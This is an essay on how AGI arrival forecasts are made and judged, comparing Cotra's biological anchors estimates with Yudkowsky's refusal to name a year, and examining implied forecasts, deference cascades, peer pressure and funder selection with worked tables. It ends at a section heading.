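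Defenders of imprecision also appeal to a problem that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability fits this preference, because they seem to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Strict Bayesians think these people are making a mistake. The defenders think it is reasonable to treat known odds differently from unknown ones, and the date of AGI is much more like the second urn.

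The philosopher Adam Elga objected in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that imprecise probabilities can allow people to turn down free money. His example works for AGI too. Suppose someone's probabilities for AGI by 2040 range from 20% to 80%, and they receive two offers, one right after the other.

| Bet | AGI by 2040 | No AGI by 2040 | Worth taking if the chance of AGI is |
|---|---|---|---|
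| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | below 60% |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | above 40% |

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them, because A is worth taking if the chance is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But the person with the range may refuse A because the chance could be 70%, and then refuse B because it could be 30%. One defence is that they should judge the two bets as a package, which is profitable at every probability in the range. Elga challenges defenders of this view to explain why a bet someone has already turned down should affect whether they take the next one.

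Philosophers still disagree about this. Bayesians have a strong case that a person's decisions should be consistent with one another, and someone who runs a large budget would do well to choose a working figure. But that doesn't mean they should give this figure to a colleague who asks what they believe, because the colleague may mistake it for a measurement. A commenter on a rerun of Yudkowsky's post “I don't know” similarly wrote that it usually helps to work out privately what one's ignorance implies, but that "I don't know" is often the most efficient thing to say aloud.

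### What Cotra forecast

The dispute over the biological anchors report is a good test case because one side published a detailed forecast and the other declined to name a year. Cotra gave a full probability distribution in 2020 and revised it in August 2022.

| Chance of transformative AI | Cotra's 2020 date | Cotra's 2022 date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | about 2036 | about 2030 |
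| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Linear interpolation between Cotra's 2020 figures for 2036 and 2050 gives about a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Her model estimated when someone could afford to train such a system, which might be some time before anyone did. Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, reports a 10% chance that training would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

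She later wrote that she would have given "meaningfully different numbers" on different days, and that she expected her 2022 numbers to be volatile too. She revised her forecast mainly because she had come to think the AI would need to do less. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest.

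Readers tested the new distribution at once, which they could not have done with "I don't know". One of them noticed that it implied a chance of 3.75% a year from 2036 to 2040 but only 1% a year in the following decade, and thought the drop was too steep. Someone defended the drop, replying that spending on AI was growing too fast to last, so progress would slow if the boom ended without transformative AI.

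People sometimes repeated Cotra's median without her caveats. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) shared her revision on the EA Forum, and a reader, Yonatan Cale, suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 to the title so that nobody would think "we're ok until 2040". A later defender of Cotra compared her forecast to life expectancy. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live until about 2020, but nobody would have called this a doctrine that she would die in 2020.

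Yudkowsky doesn't think that stating a 10% chance of early arrival excuses a late median forecast. In his analogy, he is on a sinking steamship, shouting at people to get to the lifeboats, when an expert in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. The expert is accurately reporting a belief, but the announcement makes the passengers less likely to move.

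The median now looks much too late. Alexander traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that let developers get more from the same computation. Cotra had assumed that these added about 30% a year, but more recent data put the figure near 200%. Combined with other growth, this meant effective computation rose 10.7-fold each year, instead of the 3.6-fold assumed in her model and a later version of it. A trillion-fold increase, the kind the model required, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on the algorithmic progress part of the model, which she based mainly on one paper about image recognition.

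### What Yudkowsky replied

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that forecasts of this kind relied on the wrong facts. The computation that AGI requires falls as people learn more about how to build it, while the computation they can afford rises. AGI becomes possible when they can afford the amount required, but nobody can chart how that requirement falls over time, and he thought it couldn't be worked out from biology. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody thinks AGI should have arrived when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts.

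Yudkowsky gave reasons for his "I don't know." He named the quantity a forecaster would need, explained why nobody had it, and said he expected that to change shortly before AGI, once people began to guess correctly how to build it. An invented character in his essay insists that a humble person must centre their uncertainty on the only estimate available. Yudkowsky rejects this because being the only estimate available doesn't give a number any connection to the answer.

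Yudkowsky had himself forecast specific years when he was young. In 1999 he called 2020 "the most realistic estimate" for an AI that would improve itself past human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. By the time he wrote the essay, he thought that naming years did harm, but he conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a timeline distribution with a median "well before 2050".

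He later summed up his answer to Cotra in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, writing that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on hearing in which direction she was wrong, her timelines were too long. He added that "I don't know" is a better answer than "a bunch of wrong stuff". His reply expressed uncertainty but still put an upper bound on his own median, since anyone who thinks a median of 2050 is predictably too late must have an earlier one.

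The two sides disagree about whether later events support Yudkowsky's criticism. Alexander thinks that the trends Cotra relied on have mostly held, and that the new approach to AI that Yudkowsky expected has yet to appear. He still credits Yudkowsky with reasoning correctly that AGI would come before 2050, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because people would find better ones. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that one big change did occur when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering.

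That essay also explains why averaging several estimates may not help. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of about two in a random direction, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of four to five, which is often good enough. But the method fails if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the question, and one of Cotra's anchors counted all the computation performed by animal brains during evolution, most of it by nematode worms. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancelled out and that removing them barely changes the result. The objection is that people should doubt the other anchors too, because the same process produced them.

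### The forecasts that others inferred

In 2025, Yudkowsky called the 2050 median "nuts in retrospect" in a LessWrong discussion. One commenter replied that it was "bad manners" to criticise people for making clear predictions when he hadn't publicly made any himself. Another disagreed, saying that "well before 2050" was already a fairly unambiguous prediction. They took it to mean a median of 2045 at the latest, and more likely around 2040, and thought critics could fault Yudkowsky only for not being more specific.

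A third commenter asked why, if he had meant 2040, he was so scornful of a forecast that gave about 25% by that year, since the difference between 25% and 50% was "approximately nothing". The commenter later retracted this, admitting to being "just cross", but the two forecasts are close enough that neither outcome would justify calling the less accurate forecaster a fool. If transformative AI arrives by 2040, the person who said 50% will have given that outcome twice the probability the other did, and if it doesn't, the person who said 25% will have given that outcome one and a half times the probability, 75% against 50%.

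Others thought he had implied a much earlier date. In December 2025, a commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed to his bet with Caplan and to a December 2022 tweet in which he guessed that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten", which would be in about September 2028. The commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity, and argued that if such AI came after 2037, his implied forecast would have done worse than Cotra's explicit one. Someone else also cited his prediction-market bets, at prices of up to 40%, that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, and arrived at a median of 2029 with very wide uncertainty.

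Readers of the same record therefore inferred medians more than ten years apart, and his score depends on which median is used. Comparing an early median with Cotra's forecast for 2040 also requires guessing how much probability falls between that median and 2040. For someone with a median of 2029, the table uses a probability of 80% by 2040.

| Forecast attributed to Yudkowsky | Chance by 2040 | If transformative AI arrives by 2040 | If it doesn't |
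|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 2040 | 50% | He gains by 2 to 1 | Cotra gains by 3 to 2 |
| Median of 2029 | 80% (assumed) | He gains by 3.2 to 1 | Cotra gains by 3.75 to 1 |

An observer who chooses a row after the outcome is known can make him look better or worse. If AI arrives soon, his admirers could cite the early date and his opponents could cite "I don't know". If it doesn't, each side could cite the other answer.

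A single deadline also hides differences in timing. A friend of Cotra's estimated that Cotra would have given AGI about a 10% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2036, and that people with short timelines might have given it 40%. If AGI arrived in that period, that would favour their forecast over hers by four to one. But Yudkowsky gave no figure for those years, so he can't fairly claim that advantage.

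Implied forecasts have other weaknesses. The phrase "a fair chance" misled Kennedy about the Bay of Pigs, so it is a poor guide to anyone's median. Yudkowsky was also using the tweet to argue that AGI would take "surprisingly long". And extinction is a different event from the arrival of AGI. If AGI is what kills people, a 40% chance of extinction by 2030 implies at least a 40% chance of AGI by then, but it doesn't show how much higher the chance of AGI is.

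People's actions are a misleading guide to their timelines when those actions depend on more than probability. Someone familiar with Open Philanthropy's grants thought that most of its AI safety money went to scenarios with AGI in less than 30 years, even though its staff's typical median forecast around 2020 was about 30 years away. The staff thought they could do more good if AGI came early. Anyone who inferred a median from the grants would have guessed too early a date, and could make the same mistake about someone who campaigns as if AI could kill everyone soon.

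Silence about a forecast is even weaker evidence of what someone believes, because people choose which forecasts to attack partly by how influential the forecasts are and whether an attack might work. The commenter who inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 noted that Yudkowsky had loudly attacked the 2050 median but had hardly ever objected to very short timelines. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't complained about the title *AI 2027* because he didn't expect it to have any effect.

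Implied forecasts can still narrow down what someone believes. Yudkowsky's concession rules out a median of 2060, and his remarks as a whole make a median in the late 2040s hard to believe, so the commenter was right that he had said more than "I don't know". But the evidence doesn't support a particular year, and the simplest way to get one would have been to ask him which reading was correct.

### Does a critic owe a rival number?

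Demanding a rival forecast from every critic would have silenced some of the best criticism of the report. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a seemingly complicated model might depend on one or two rough guesses, and briefly mentioned that the figure for algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about the main target, the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, but the figure for algorithmic progress turned out to be the largest error. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. These observations were more useful for correcting the model than another date for AGI would have been.

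The same goes for *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo has invited critics to write their own scenarios, but one LessWrong commenter objected that this asks them to predict far more than most criticisms require. The critic titotal, for example, showed that a curve had too many adjustable parameters without needing to know what will happen in 2027.

Yet a planner who learns that a premise is false also needs to know whether the critic expects the error to make the estimate too early or too late. If both are equally likely, the planner should widen the distribution but may have no reason to move the median. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought Yudkowsky shouldn't have given a direction, and should have said only that if AGI came late, it wouldn't be for Cotra's reasons. Yudkowsky replied that there was "a certain justice" in the demand for a direction. When someone offers their best estimate and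 a critic calls it invalid, they can fairly ask which way it is wrong.

Researchers who won't give a number can still say how their forecast differs from someone else's. In 2022 one of Cotra's readers wrote that their median was somewhat earlier than hers (2040) and their probability for 2050 substantially higher than hers (60%), but that they lacked the "knowledge, courage, or epistemic virtue" to be more explicit. Other readers could work out quite a lot from this, but only because Cotra had published her figures, so critics who answer this way rely on somebody else being explicit.

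The complaint about manners is strongest on the question of incentives. If a community holds people to the numbers they publish and lets everyone else be vague, the safest course is to hint. One commenter argued that people shouldn't be rewarded for joking predictions when others write 100-page reports. The reply was that believing someone made a prediction is a judgement about what they meant, not a reward or a punishment. That is a fair point about how to interpret people, but they still have an incentive to hint, because a hint is easier to disown than a published number.

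Critics who want credit for being right have to risk being publicly wrong, as the people they criticise do. *My AI Predictions for 2027* makes public predictions because its writer, who thinks *AI 2027* is far off, realised that gloating at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count without them. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argued that long reports are easy to produce and sound judgement is hard to come by, citing the story of an engineer who charged $5 for making a chalk mark on a broken machine and $495 for knowing where to put it. Some expertise is like that, but the engineer's customers could see whether the machine worked afterwards. Nobody can check a critic's judgement about timelines in the same way unless the critic has written down a prediction.

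Sometimes declining to give a number is the expert answer. Another commenter there, an analyst, described writing a report in 2015 on how large the market for carbon-fibre car parts would be ten years later. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so the analyst persuaded their employer that no estimate would help anyone make a decision. The analyst explained why in the introduction and used the rest of the report to set out what might happen and how to respond in each case, so readers could still plan without a forecast.

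Critics need more support for stronger claims. Pointing out a false premise requires only an argument, while a critic who says that a median is too late should ideally also give some idea of the size of the error. Calling people fools for believing that median is a much stronger claim, because it implies that a sensible person at the time would have given a very different probability. Yudkowsky could have supported this claim by stating that probability in 2021, when nobody could accuse him of hindsight.

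## How do peers affect the number a forecaster gives?

Colleagues and the wider community exert peer pressure on forecasters through ridicule, disapproval and loss of standing. When a critic calls people fools for their median forecast, for example, everyone listening learns which medians are safe to state. Peers can also influence a forecast without criticizing anyone. One LessWrong writer distinguishes active social pressure, which people notice and can resist, from passive pressure, which shapes their idea of what is reasonable. A forecaster who has resisted every open demand to conform may still never consider a date that nobody around them has mentioned.

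### Fear and false calm

Fear of looking foolish can keep people from sharing their forecasts. In a LessWrong discussion in the early 2020s, Kokotajlo wrote that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so in public, or were evasive about their arguments. He said some feared giving dangerous ideas away, but he also thought short timelines carried more stigma because the public found them crazier than long ones.

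Fear of looking unreasonable can also change the number people give. Suppose ten researchers each have a private median of ten years from now but think everyone else's is 40. If nobody speaks, all ten may go on believing that their view is unusual. If they have to answer, and each tries to look reasonable by going halfway to what they think the others believe, they will all say 25 years. In a second round they will go halfway from ten to 25 and say 17.5, and in a third they will say about 14. Even cautious answers would gradually reveal what the group thinks, which is an argument for expecting people to answer. But this works only if they answer repeatedly and had a view of their own to begin with.

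When people judge whether something is dangerous, they also look at how others react. The psychologists Latané and Darley (1968) studied this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* by letting smoke into a room where people were sitting. *Bystander Apathy* reports the results.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% |
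| Three participants | 38% |
| One participant with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If each of the three participants had acted as people did when alone, at least one would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

Psychologists usually give two explanations. One is that each person hopes somebody else will raise the alarm. The other, called pluralistic ignorance, is that people try to look calm while they check whether others are worried, so everyone sees calm people and concludes that nothing is wrong. Pluralistic ignorance is more relevant to AI timelines. A privately worried researcher may hear colleagues discuss AGI as if it were distant and take their calm as evidence that it is, when they are calm only because everyone else seems to be.

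The actors had agreed to ignore the smoke, so their calm contained no information about it, whereas colleagues' calm can be informative if some of them have studied the question. Researchers also have years to read one another's arguments, while the participants had to react within minutes. The experiment therefore shows that people can misread a group's calm, but not how often AI researchers do. A newcomer may likewise take colleagues' fear as evidence, even if those colleagues are afraid only because the others are.

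### Seeing other people's estimates

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the median of a group's guesses can be more accurate than an expert's estimate. This "wisdom of crowds" depends on individual errors cancelling out, so it can fail when people influence one another.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 participants answered factual questions and could revise their answers over five rounds. Some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer, and a control group saw neither. Participants who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's collective error did not improve. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, which made the range a worse guide for outsiders.

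Invented medians for AGI show why a narrower range can mislead.

| | Five people's medians | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2028, 2035, 2045, 2055, 2070 | about 2047 |
| After discussion | 2040, 2043, 2046, 2050, 2054 | about 2047 |

If AGI arrives in 2030, both averages are wrong by the same amount. But a planner who saw the first list would know that one forecaster thought AGI could be very near, while the second list makes 2030 look almost impossible.

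Later work suggests that influence sometimes helps. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They represented a group with one influential member as

group estimate = ω × (that member's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (everyone's average)

where ω runs from 0, when everyone has an equal voice, to 1, when one person decides. Concentrated influence tended to improve accuracy when the first estimates were heavily skewed, with a few very large values. When they were not, groups did better if influence was spread evenly.

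AI timelines are often skewed like this, because some people expect AGI to take centuries. Suppose ten people expect it in 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 500 years. Their average is 67.5 years, almost entirely because of the last person. If someone who said 20 has a weight of one third (ω = 1/3), the group's estimate falls to about 52. That is an improvement if AGI is 20 years away, but the median is already 20 without anyone influencing the others. Forecasters usually report medians, so the case for letting a few people dominate is weaker than the study might suggest.

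The model also assumes that the influential member is chosen at random. Communities choose whom to listen to, perhaps because that person has done the most work or because their conclusions are comfortable. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes relying more on people who hardly change their answers when they see everyone else's. On factual questions, such people may have good reason to be confident. But someone who never changes an AGI forecast might know more than their colleagues or might just not be listening, and there is no answer yet to check the forecast against.

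### Ten forecasts, three judgements

Forecasts can lose their independence through deference as well as discussion. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that only a small fraction of the people who state a timeline may have worked one out themselves. People may be treating each other's numbers as fresh evidence when all the numbers come from the same ten or so people.

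Suppose ten people at a workshop all give medians close to 2050. Eight took theirs from the biological anchors report and the other two each worked out their own, so the ten answers reflect only three judgements. If a single judgement is typically wrong by ten years and the three errors are independent, the accuracy of the average depends on whether a listener averages the ten answers or the three judgements.

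| How the listener treats the answers | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly assumes ten independent judgements | 10 ÷ √10 | about 3 years |
| Averages all ten, including the copies | 10 × √(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) | about 8 years |
| Counts the report once and each of the other two once | 10 ÷ √3 | about 6 years |

A listener who averages all ten answers will think the result is accurate to about three years, but it is accurate only to about eight, hardly better than reading the report alone. If the report's author then moves her median ten years earlier and her eight followers do the same, the average moves eight years earlier, and an onlooker would think the field had changed its mind when only the author had reconsidered the evidence.

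People can form a cascade without being lazy or afraid. Imagine a group in which people announce in turn whether they expect AGI before or after 2040, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The first two say "after". The third has evidence for "before", but the other two's evidence outweighs it, so the sensible answer is still "after". Everyone who follows is in the same position and gives the same answer. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two both had misleading evidence, in which case everyone is wrong.

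Numbers can prevent this kind of cascade. If everyone started at 50% and announced a probability, the third person would give "after" 70%, whereas someone whose evidence agreed with the first two would give it 93%. Listeners could then work out that the third person had contrary evidence. Probabilities lose this advantage over words when the third person repeats a number they heard.

A survey from October 2022 gives some idea of how many people were relying on the same sources. In it, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong said whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own independent view, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, each mentioned at least about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving more points to first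 choices than to third choices did not change the overall picture. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky into an Open Philanthropy cluster because their views depended on similar arguments, so three of the five people named most often were not fully independent of one another.

The respondents were volunteers and probably did not represent even the users of the two forums. They ranked people without saying how much weight they gave each one, so we can't tell from the survey how far Cotra moved anyone's median. The survey may also overstate how independently respondents formed their views. One reader suspected that people claimed to have their own view because it was "cool" to have one, and another suggested that the results showed whom people *claim* to defer to. A third admitted that even when they thought they had their own view, it was heavily influenced by Cotra's 2040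 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five or seven years. This reader said they would have given both forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

Kokotajlo tried to measure the effect of deference by asking readers of one of his LessWrong posts for both their independent timelines and their final ones. The independent timelines were notably shorter, which he called weak evidence that cascades were making people's timelines longer.

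Deference within a group can't explain such a gap by itself. If ten people each move halfway to the group's average, their range halves but the average stays the same. On balance, the readers must have been deferring to people who expected AGI later than they did, either outside the group or with unusual influence inside it. They had also just read a post by someone with short timelines, which may have temporarily shortened their independent views, so moving back towards the wider field's opinion could have been a sensible correction. The poll therefore shows that deference lengthened these readers' timelines, but not whether it made them less accurate. Progress since then suggests that the shorter views deserved more weight than they got.

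### Ridicule

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo said that the people whose views he respected had medians between about two and 40 years away. He said that people who gave "50+ years" were relatively rare among timelines experts, and called them "pretty silly". His critic replied that the most comprehensive investigation had a median of 35 years and a 35% chance that AGI was more than 50 years away. The critic worried that Kokotajlo would start a cascade by presenting his view as the consensus without evidence that others could check. Kokotajlo answered that he was claiming no consensus, and that calling ten years "short" also treated somebody's preferred date as normal. They agreed to use numbers instead of "short" and "long".

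Ridicule can distort the apparent balance of opinion without changing anyone's mind. If 50 researchers expect AGI before 2035 and 50 expect it later, but ridicule silences 10 of the first group and 30 of the second, an audience will hear from 40 of the first and 20 of the second. Two thirds of the speakers will expect AGI before 2035, and newcomers who count opinions will take this as evidence for the earlier date. If ridicule instead silenced 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, the same newcomers would see a majority for the later date.

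*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* agrees with Yudkowsky about the biological anchors report but makes fun of him for arguing with an invented character, joking about a story in which "Moronicus" shouts the opponent's views and "Smartior" explains the author's. It warns that belittling an opponent is risky because it makes losing to them more humiliating. People also ridicule forecasts of risk. One participant in a 2025 discussion of Open Philanthropy considered people who put the chance of AI ruin at only about 10% "biased beyond hope".

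These remarks can honestly express what someone thinks of an argument. A community can't criticise bad forecasts without sometimes making a forecaster look bad. The remarks do harm when people learn that giving a certain date is embarrassing without learning what is wrong with the reasons for it.

### Which way does the pressure push?

Most of the evidence suggests that, before ChatGPT, peer pressure favoured long timelines. Mowshowitz thought in 2017 that "decades away" was the safe answer whatever a researcher believed, and several years later Kokotajlo described the stigma attached to short timelines. A defender of Cotra's biological anchors report recalls that many effective altruists had even longer timelines than she did, and that some questioned why she put so little probability after 2100. Her median of 2050 may have looked bold to them.

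By 2025 some people were complaining of the opposite. In April that year, an EA Forum user predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent at the start of 2030. The user called the people who promote near-term forecasts insular and intolerant of disagreement, and said they seemed to be "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other", from ten years down to two.

The replies to this post give a little evidence of how the community treated a sceptic. One commenter called part of the argument "somewhat disingenuous", which the author found unnecessarily hostile. Most of the other replies were about whether the author had chosen fair tests of AI and was measuring progress correctly. The author withdrew a comparison with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, after deciding it was confusing. This looks more like ordinary argument than punishment, though we can't tell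 from it how many other sceptics kept quiet. AI has since progressed much faster than the author expected, but the community could have been right about that and still intolerant of sceptics.

Short timelines also have an advantage even when nobody is intolerant, because surprising predictions attract attention. One commenter on Valentine's essay about 2028 pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* had reached more of the public than other forecasts. Each had its own website, and *AI 2027* also had elaborate animations and a video. Another commenter agreed that coverage was biased towards very near dates. They thought this was partly reasonable, since an early arrival would require action now, but offered to help people produce similar work about later dates. Someone else replied that even if near dates deserve extra attention, being memorable is unlikely to get them the right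 amount.

Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress, so anyone responding properly to the evidence would have moved their dates earlier, even without pressure from their peers. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who are among the most prominent forecasters, moved their medians *later* for most of the year after *AI 2027* came out, even though the community was supposedly rewarding people for saying that AGI was close.

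Both pressures can act on the same person, because people have more than one set of peers. A researcher might lose standing in a university department by saying 2028 and at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area by saying 2060. Nobody has measured either effect well. The best available test would compare what people say anonymously with what they say to each audience under their own names. Kokotajlo's poll is only a rough substitute.

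### Did social pressure fix the biological anchors forecast?

In February 2026, a commenter on Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggested that peers might have influenced Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast, the most widely used one. Alexander had blamed its late median mainly on a bad underestimate of algorithmic progress. The commenter thought "social pressures and vibes" might have more or less settled the answer in advance. If so, a correct figure for algorithmic progress would not have helped, because Cotra would have adjusted other inputs until the result sounded reasonable. The commenter attributed this to the motivated reasoning that most people engage in most of the time, not to deliberate deception, and didn't claim to know which explanation was true.

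Researchers often describe algorithmic progress by how long it takes to halve the computation needed for a given result. This halving time converts to yearly growth as follows:

yearly improvement = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 system. The 2019 system needed about 44 times less than AlexNet, which corresponds to the computation needed halving roughly every 16 months, or efficiency improving about 1.7-fold a year.

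Cotra then chose slower rates, with halving times of two to three and a half years depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers could work directly to improve their score on a narrow test, but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative system. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

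The paper turned out to be a poor guide because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the large savings on it. Progress at the frontier was much faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months, or roughly a three- to four-fold improvement each year.

Alexander replied that he found the social explanation less convincing after looking further into the report. He said that Cotra could hardly have chosen another figure, because the study she used was the only one of its kind at the time, and that her other inputs were more or less correct. He thought her date would still have been much too late even if she had rounded the study's figure in the other direction.

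The passage from Cotra's report that Alexander quotes in his post also mentions a second study, published by Grace in 2013. Cotra set it aside because most of it was not about machine learning and its results were hard to convert. Christiano, who knew the study, told her that it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. So she had two sources and had to decide how to adjust them, but neither gave a rate close to the true one.

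A rough calculation shows how much this freedom was worth. Without algorithms, the model's 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective computation would have been about 2.8-fold (3.6 ÷ 1.3). Holding that part fixed, the time needed for a trillion-fold increase depends on algorithmic progress like this:

| Figure for algorithmic progress | Yearly improvement | Years for a trillion-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
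| Roughly what Cotra assumed | 1.3-fold | 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 1.7-fold | 18 |
| The fastest rate in Christiano's summary | 1.9-fold | 17 |
| Later data on frontier AI | 3-fold | 13 |

Cotra could have reached a date four or five years earlier by choosing differently among the figures she had. The other four years or so of the error came from facts missing from both studies. Alexander's explanation is therefore better for this input, though the commenter is right that Cotra had some room to choose.

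For each anchor, Cotra also set a limit on how far algorithms could improve after 2020, ranging from about 100-fold to 100,000-fold. At three-fold a year, algorithms would reach the lowest limit in just over four years, so correcting the rate without raising the limit would have changed her forecast less than the table suggests. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date without better data on algorithms.

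Kokotajlo recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, people might as well admit that they start with an intuition and choose inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, although he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

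In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander later passed on a doubt about another input, crediting a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, with noticing how Cotra had estimated the efficiency gap between the brain and the AI algorithms of 2020. She put the gap at about 300-fold, give or take a factor of ten, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they revealed little about AI in 2020. Alexander wondered whether everybody had missed this. But at growth of 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the gap shifts the date by less than two years, so adjusting this estimate would have done little to help anyone reach a chosen answer.

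The suspicion is hard to test because a sincere forecaster and one under social pressure could have written the same report. The commenter's main evidence was that Cotra later moved her forecast in the same direction as opinion around her, as did the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 5%. Cotra had written that her changes came mostly from thinking and from talking with people, not from events in the world. But people can pass on good arguments as well as pressure when they talk, and an outsider can't easily tell which changed her mind. Suppose a forecaster under pressure had a 90% chance of moving with the crowd, and an independent one had a 75% chance because she was seeing the same progress as everyone else. The move would then favour the social explanation by only 1.2 to one.

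Alexander says that Cotra's smaller mistakes all pushed the date the same way as the large one. That would be expected if she had been aiming for a late date, but three independent errors will all point in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so their direction is not decisive either. A dated record of how the result changed as she adjusted each input would be better evidence, but neither side cites one.

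The commenter admitted that the hypothesis was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify" and did not want to discourage people from building models in good faith. Another reader had often found that guesses about forecasters' motives were easy to justify but misleading, and that it was better to judge forecasters by their statements and track records. That is good advice here because an outsider can check the figure for algorithmic progress but not Cotra's motives.

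Peers may also have affected the published answer without influencing Cotra. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argued that a bureaucracy can end up giving such a report to someone who will "very sincerely" reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it. The author would then feel no pressure to adjust the answer, because the institution had in effect determined it by choosing the author.

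## How does pressure from funders and employers differ from peer pressure?

Funders and employers can ridicule a forecast they dislike, as colleagues can, but they also choose whom to pay for forecasting, a power colleagues rarely have. The forecasts they get can therefore be biased even if every forecaster is sincere. If an institution determined the conclusion of the biological anchors report by choosing its author, it used this power.

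Pressure from influence comes from people who control funding, employment, publication or policy. The table compares it with peer pressure.

| | Peer pressure | Pressure from influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | Colleagues, forum users, the wider community | Funders, employers, editors, officials |
| What a forecaster can lose | Respect, friends, invitations | A grant, a salary, a career in the field |
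| How visible it is | Ridicule is often public | Rejections are usually private and rarely explain much |
| Whether it bends many forecasts the same way | Yes within one community, but another may push the opposite way | Yes among everyone who depends on the same money, including people who never felt any pressure |
| What can help | Anonymous polls, asking people before they hear each other | Several independent funders, outside judges, funders who keep their own forecasts to themselves |

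Selection by funders and employers calls for different remedies than peer pressure because it can skew forecasts even when no one feels pressured to change theirs. Suppose 20 researchers have private median forecasts near 2035 but say 2045 in public because they fear ridicule. An anonymous poll would reveal the earlier date. Now suppose the field's typical median is 2035, but a funder has hired 20 people who sincerely believe 2045. Polling them anonymously would still give 2045, and the only way to discover the ten-year gap would be to ask people the funder didn't hire.

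Asking more of the funder's own forecasters wouldn't help much. If each has an independent error of about ten years, and selection has shifted all of them by a further ten years in one direction, the average of n forecasts is typically wrong by

√(10² + 10²/n) years

This comes to about 14 years for one forecaster, 10.5 for ten and still just over ten for a hundred.

The philosopher Toby Ord organised a private poll in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. As he recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he and seven colleagues each drew a probability curve for AGI without seeing the others' curves. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. Hiding the curves kept the eight from copying one another during the exercise, but they all worked at the same institute, so their answers can't show what equally qualified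 people elsewhere believed.

### Preparing for a known listener

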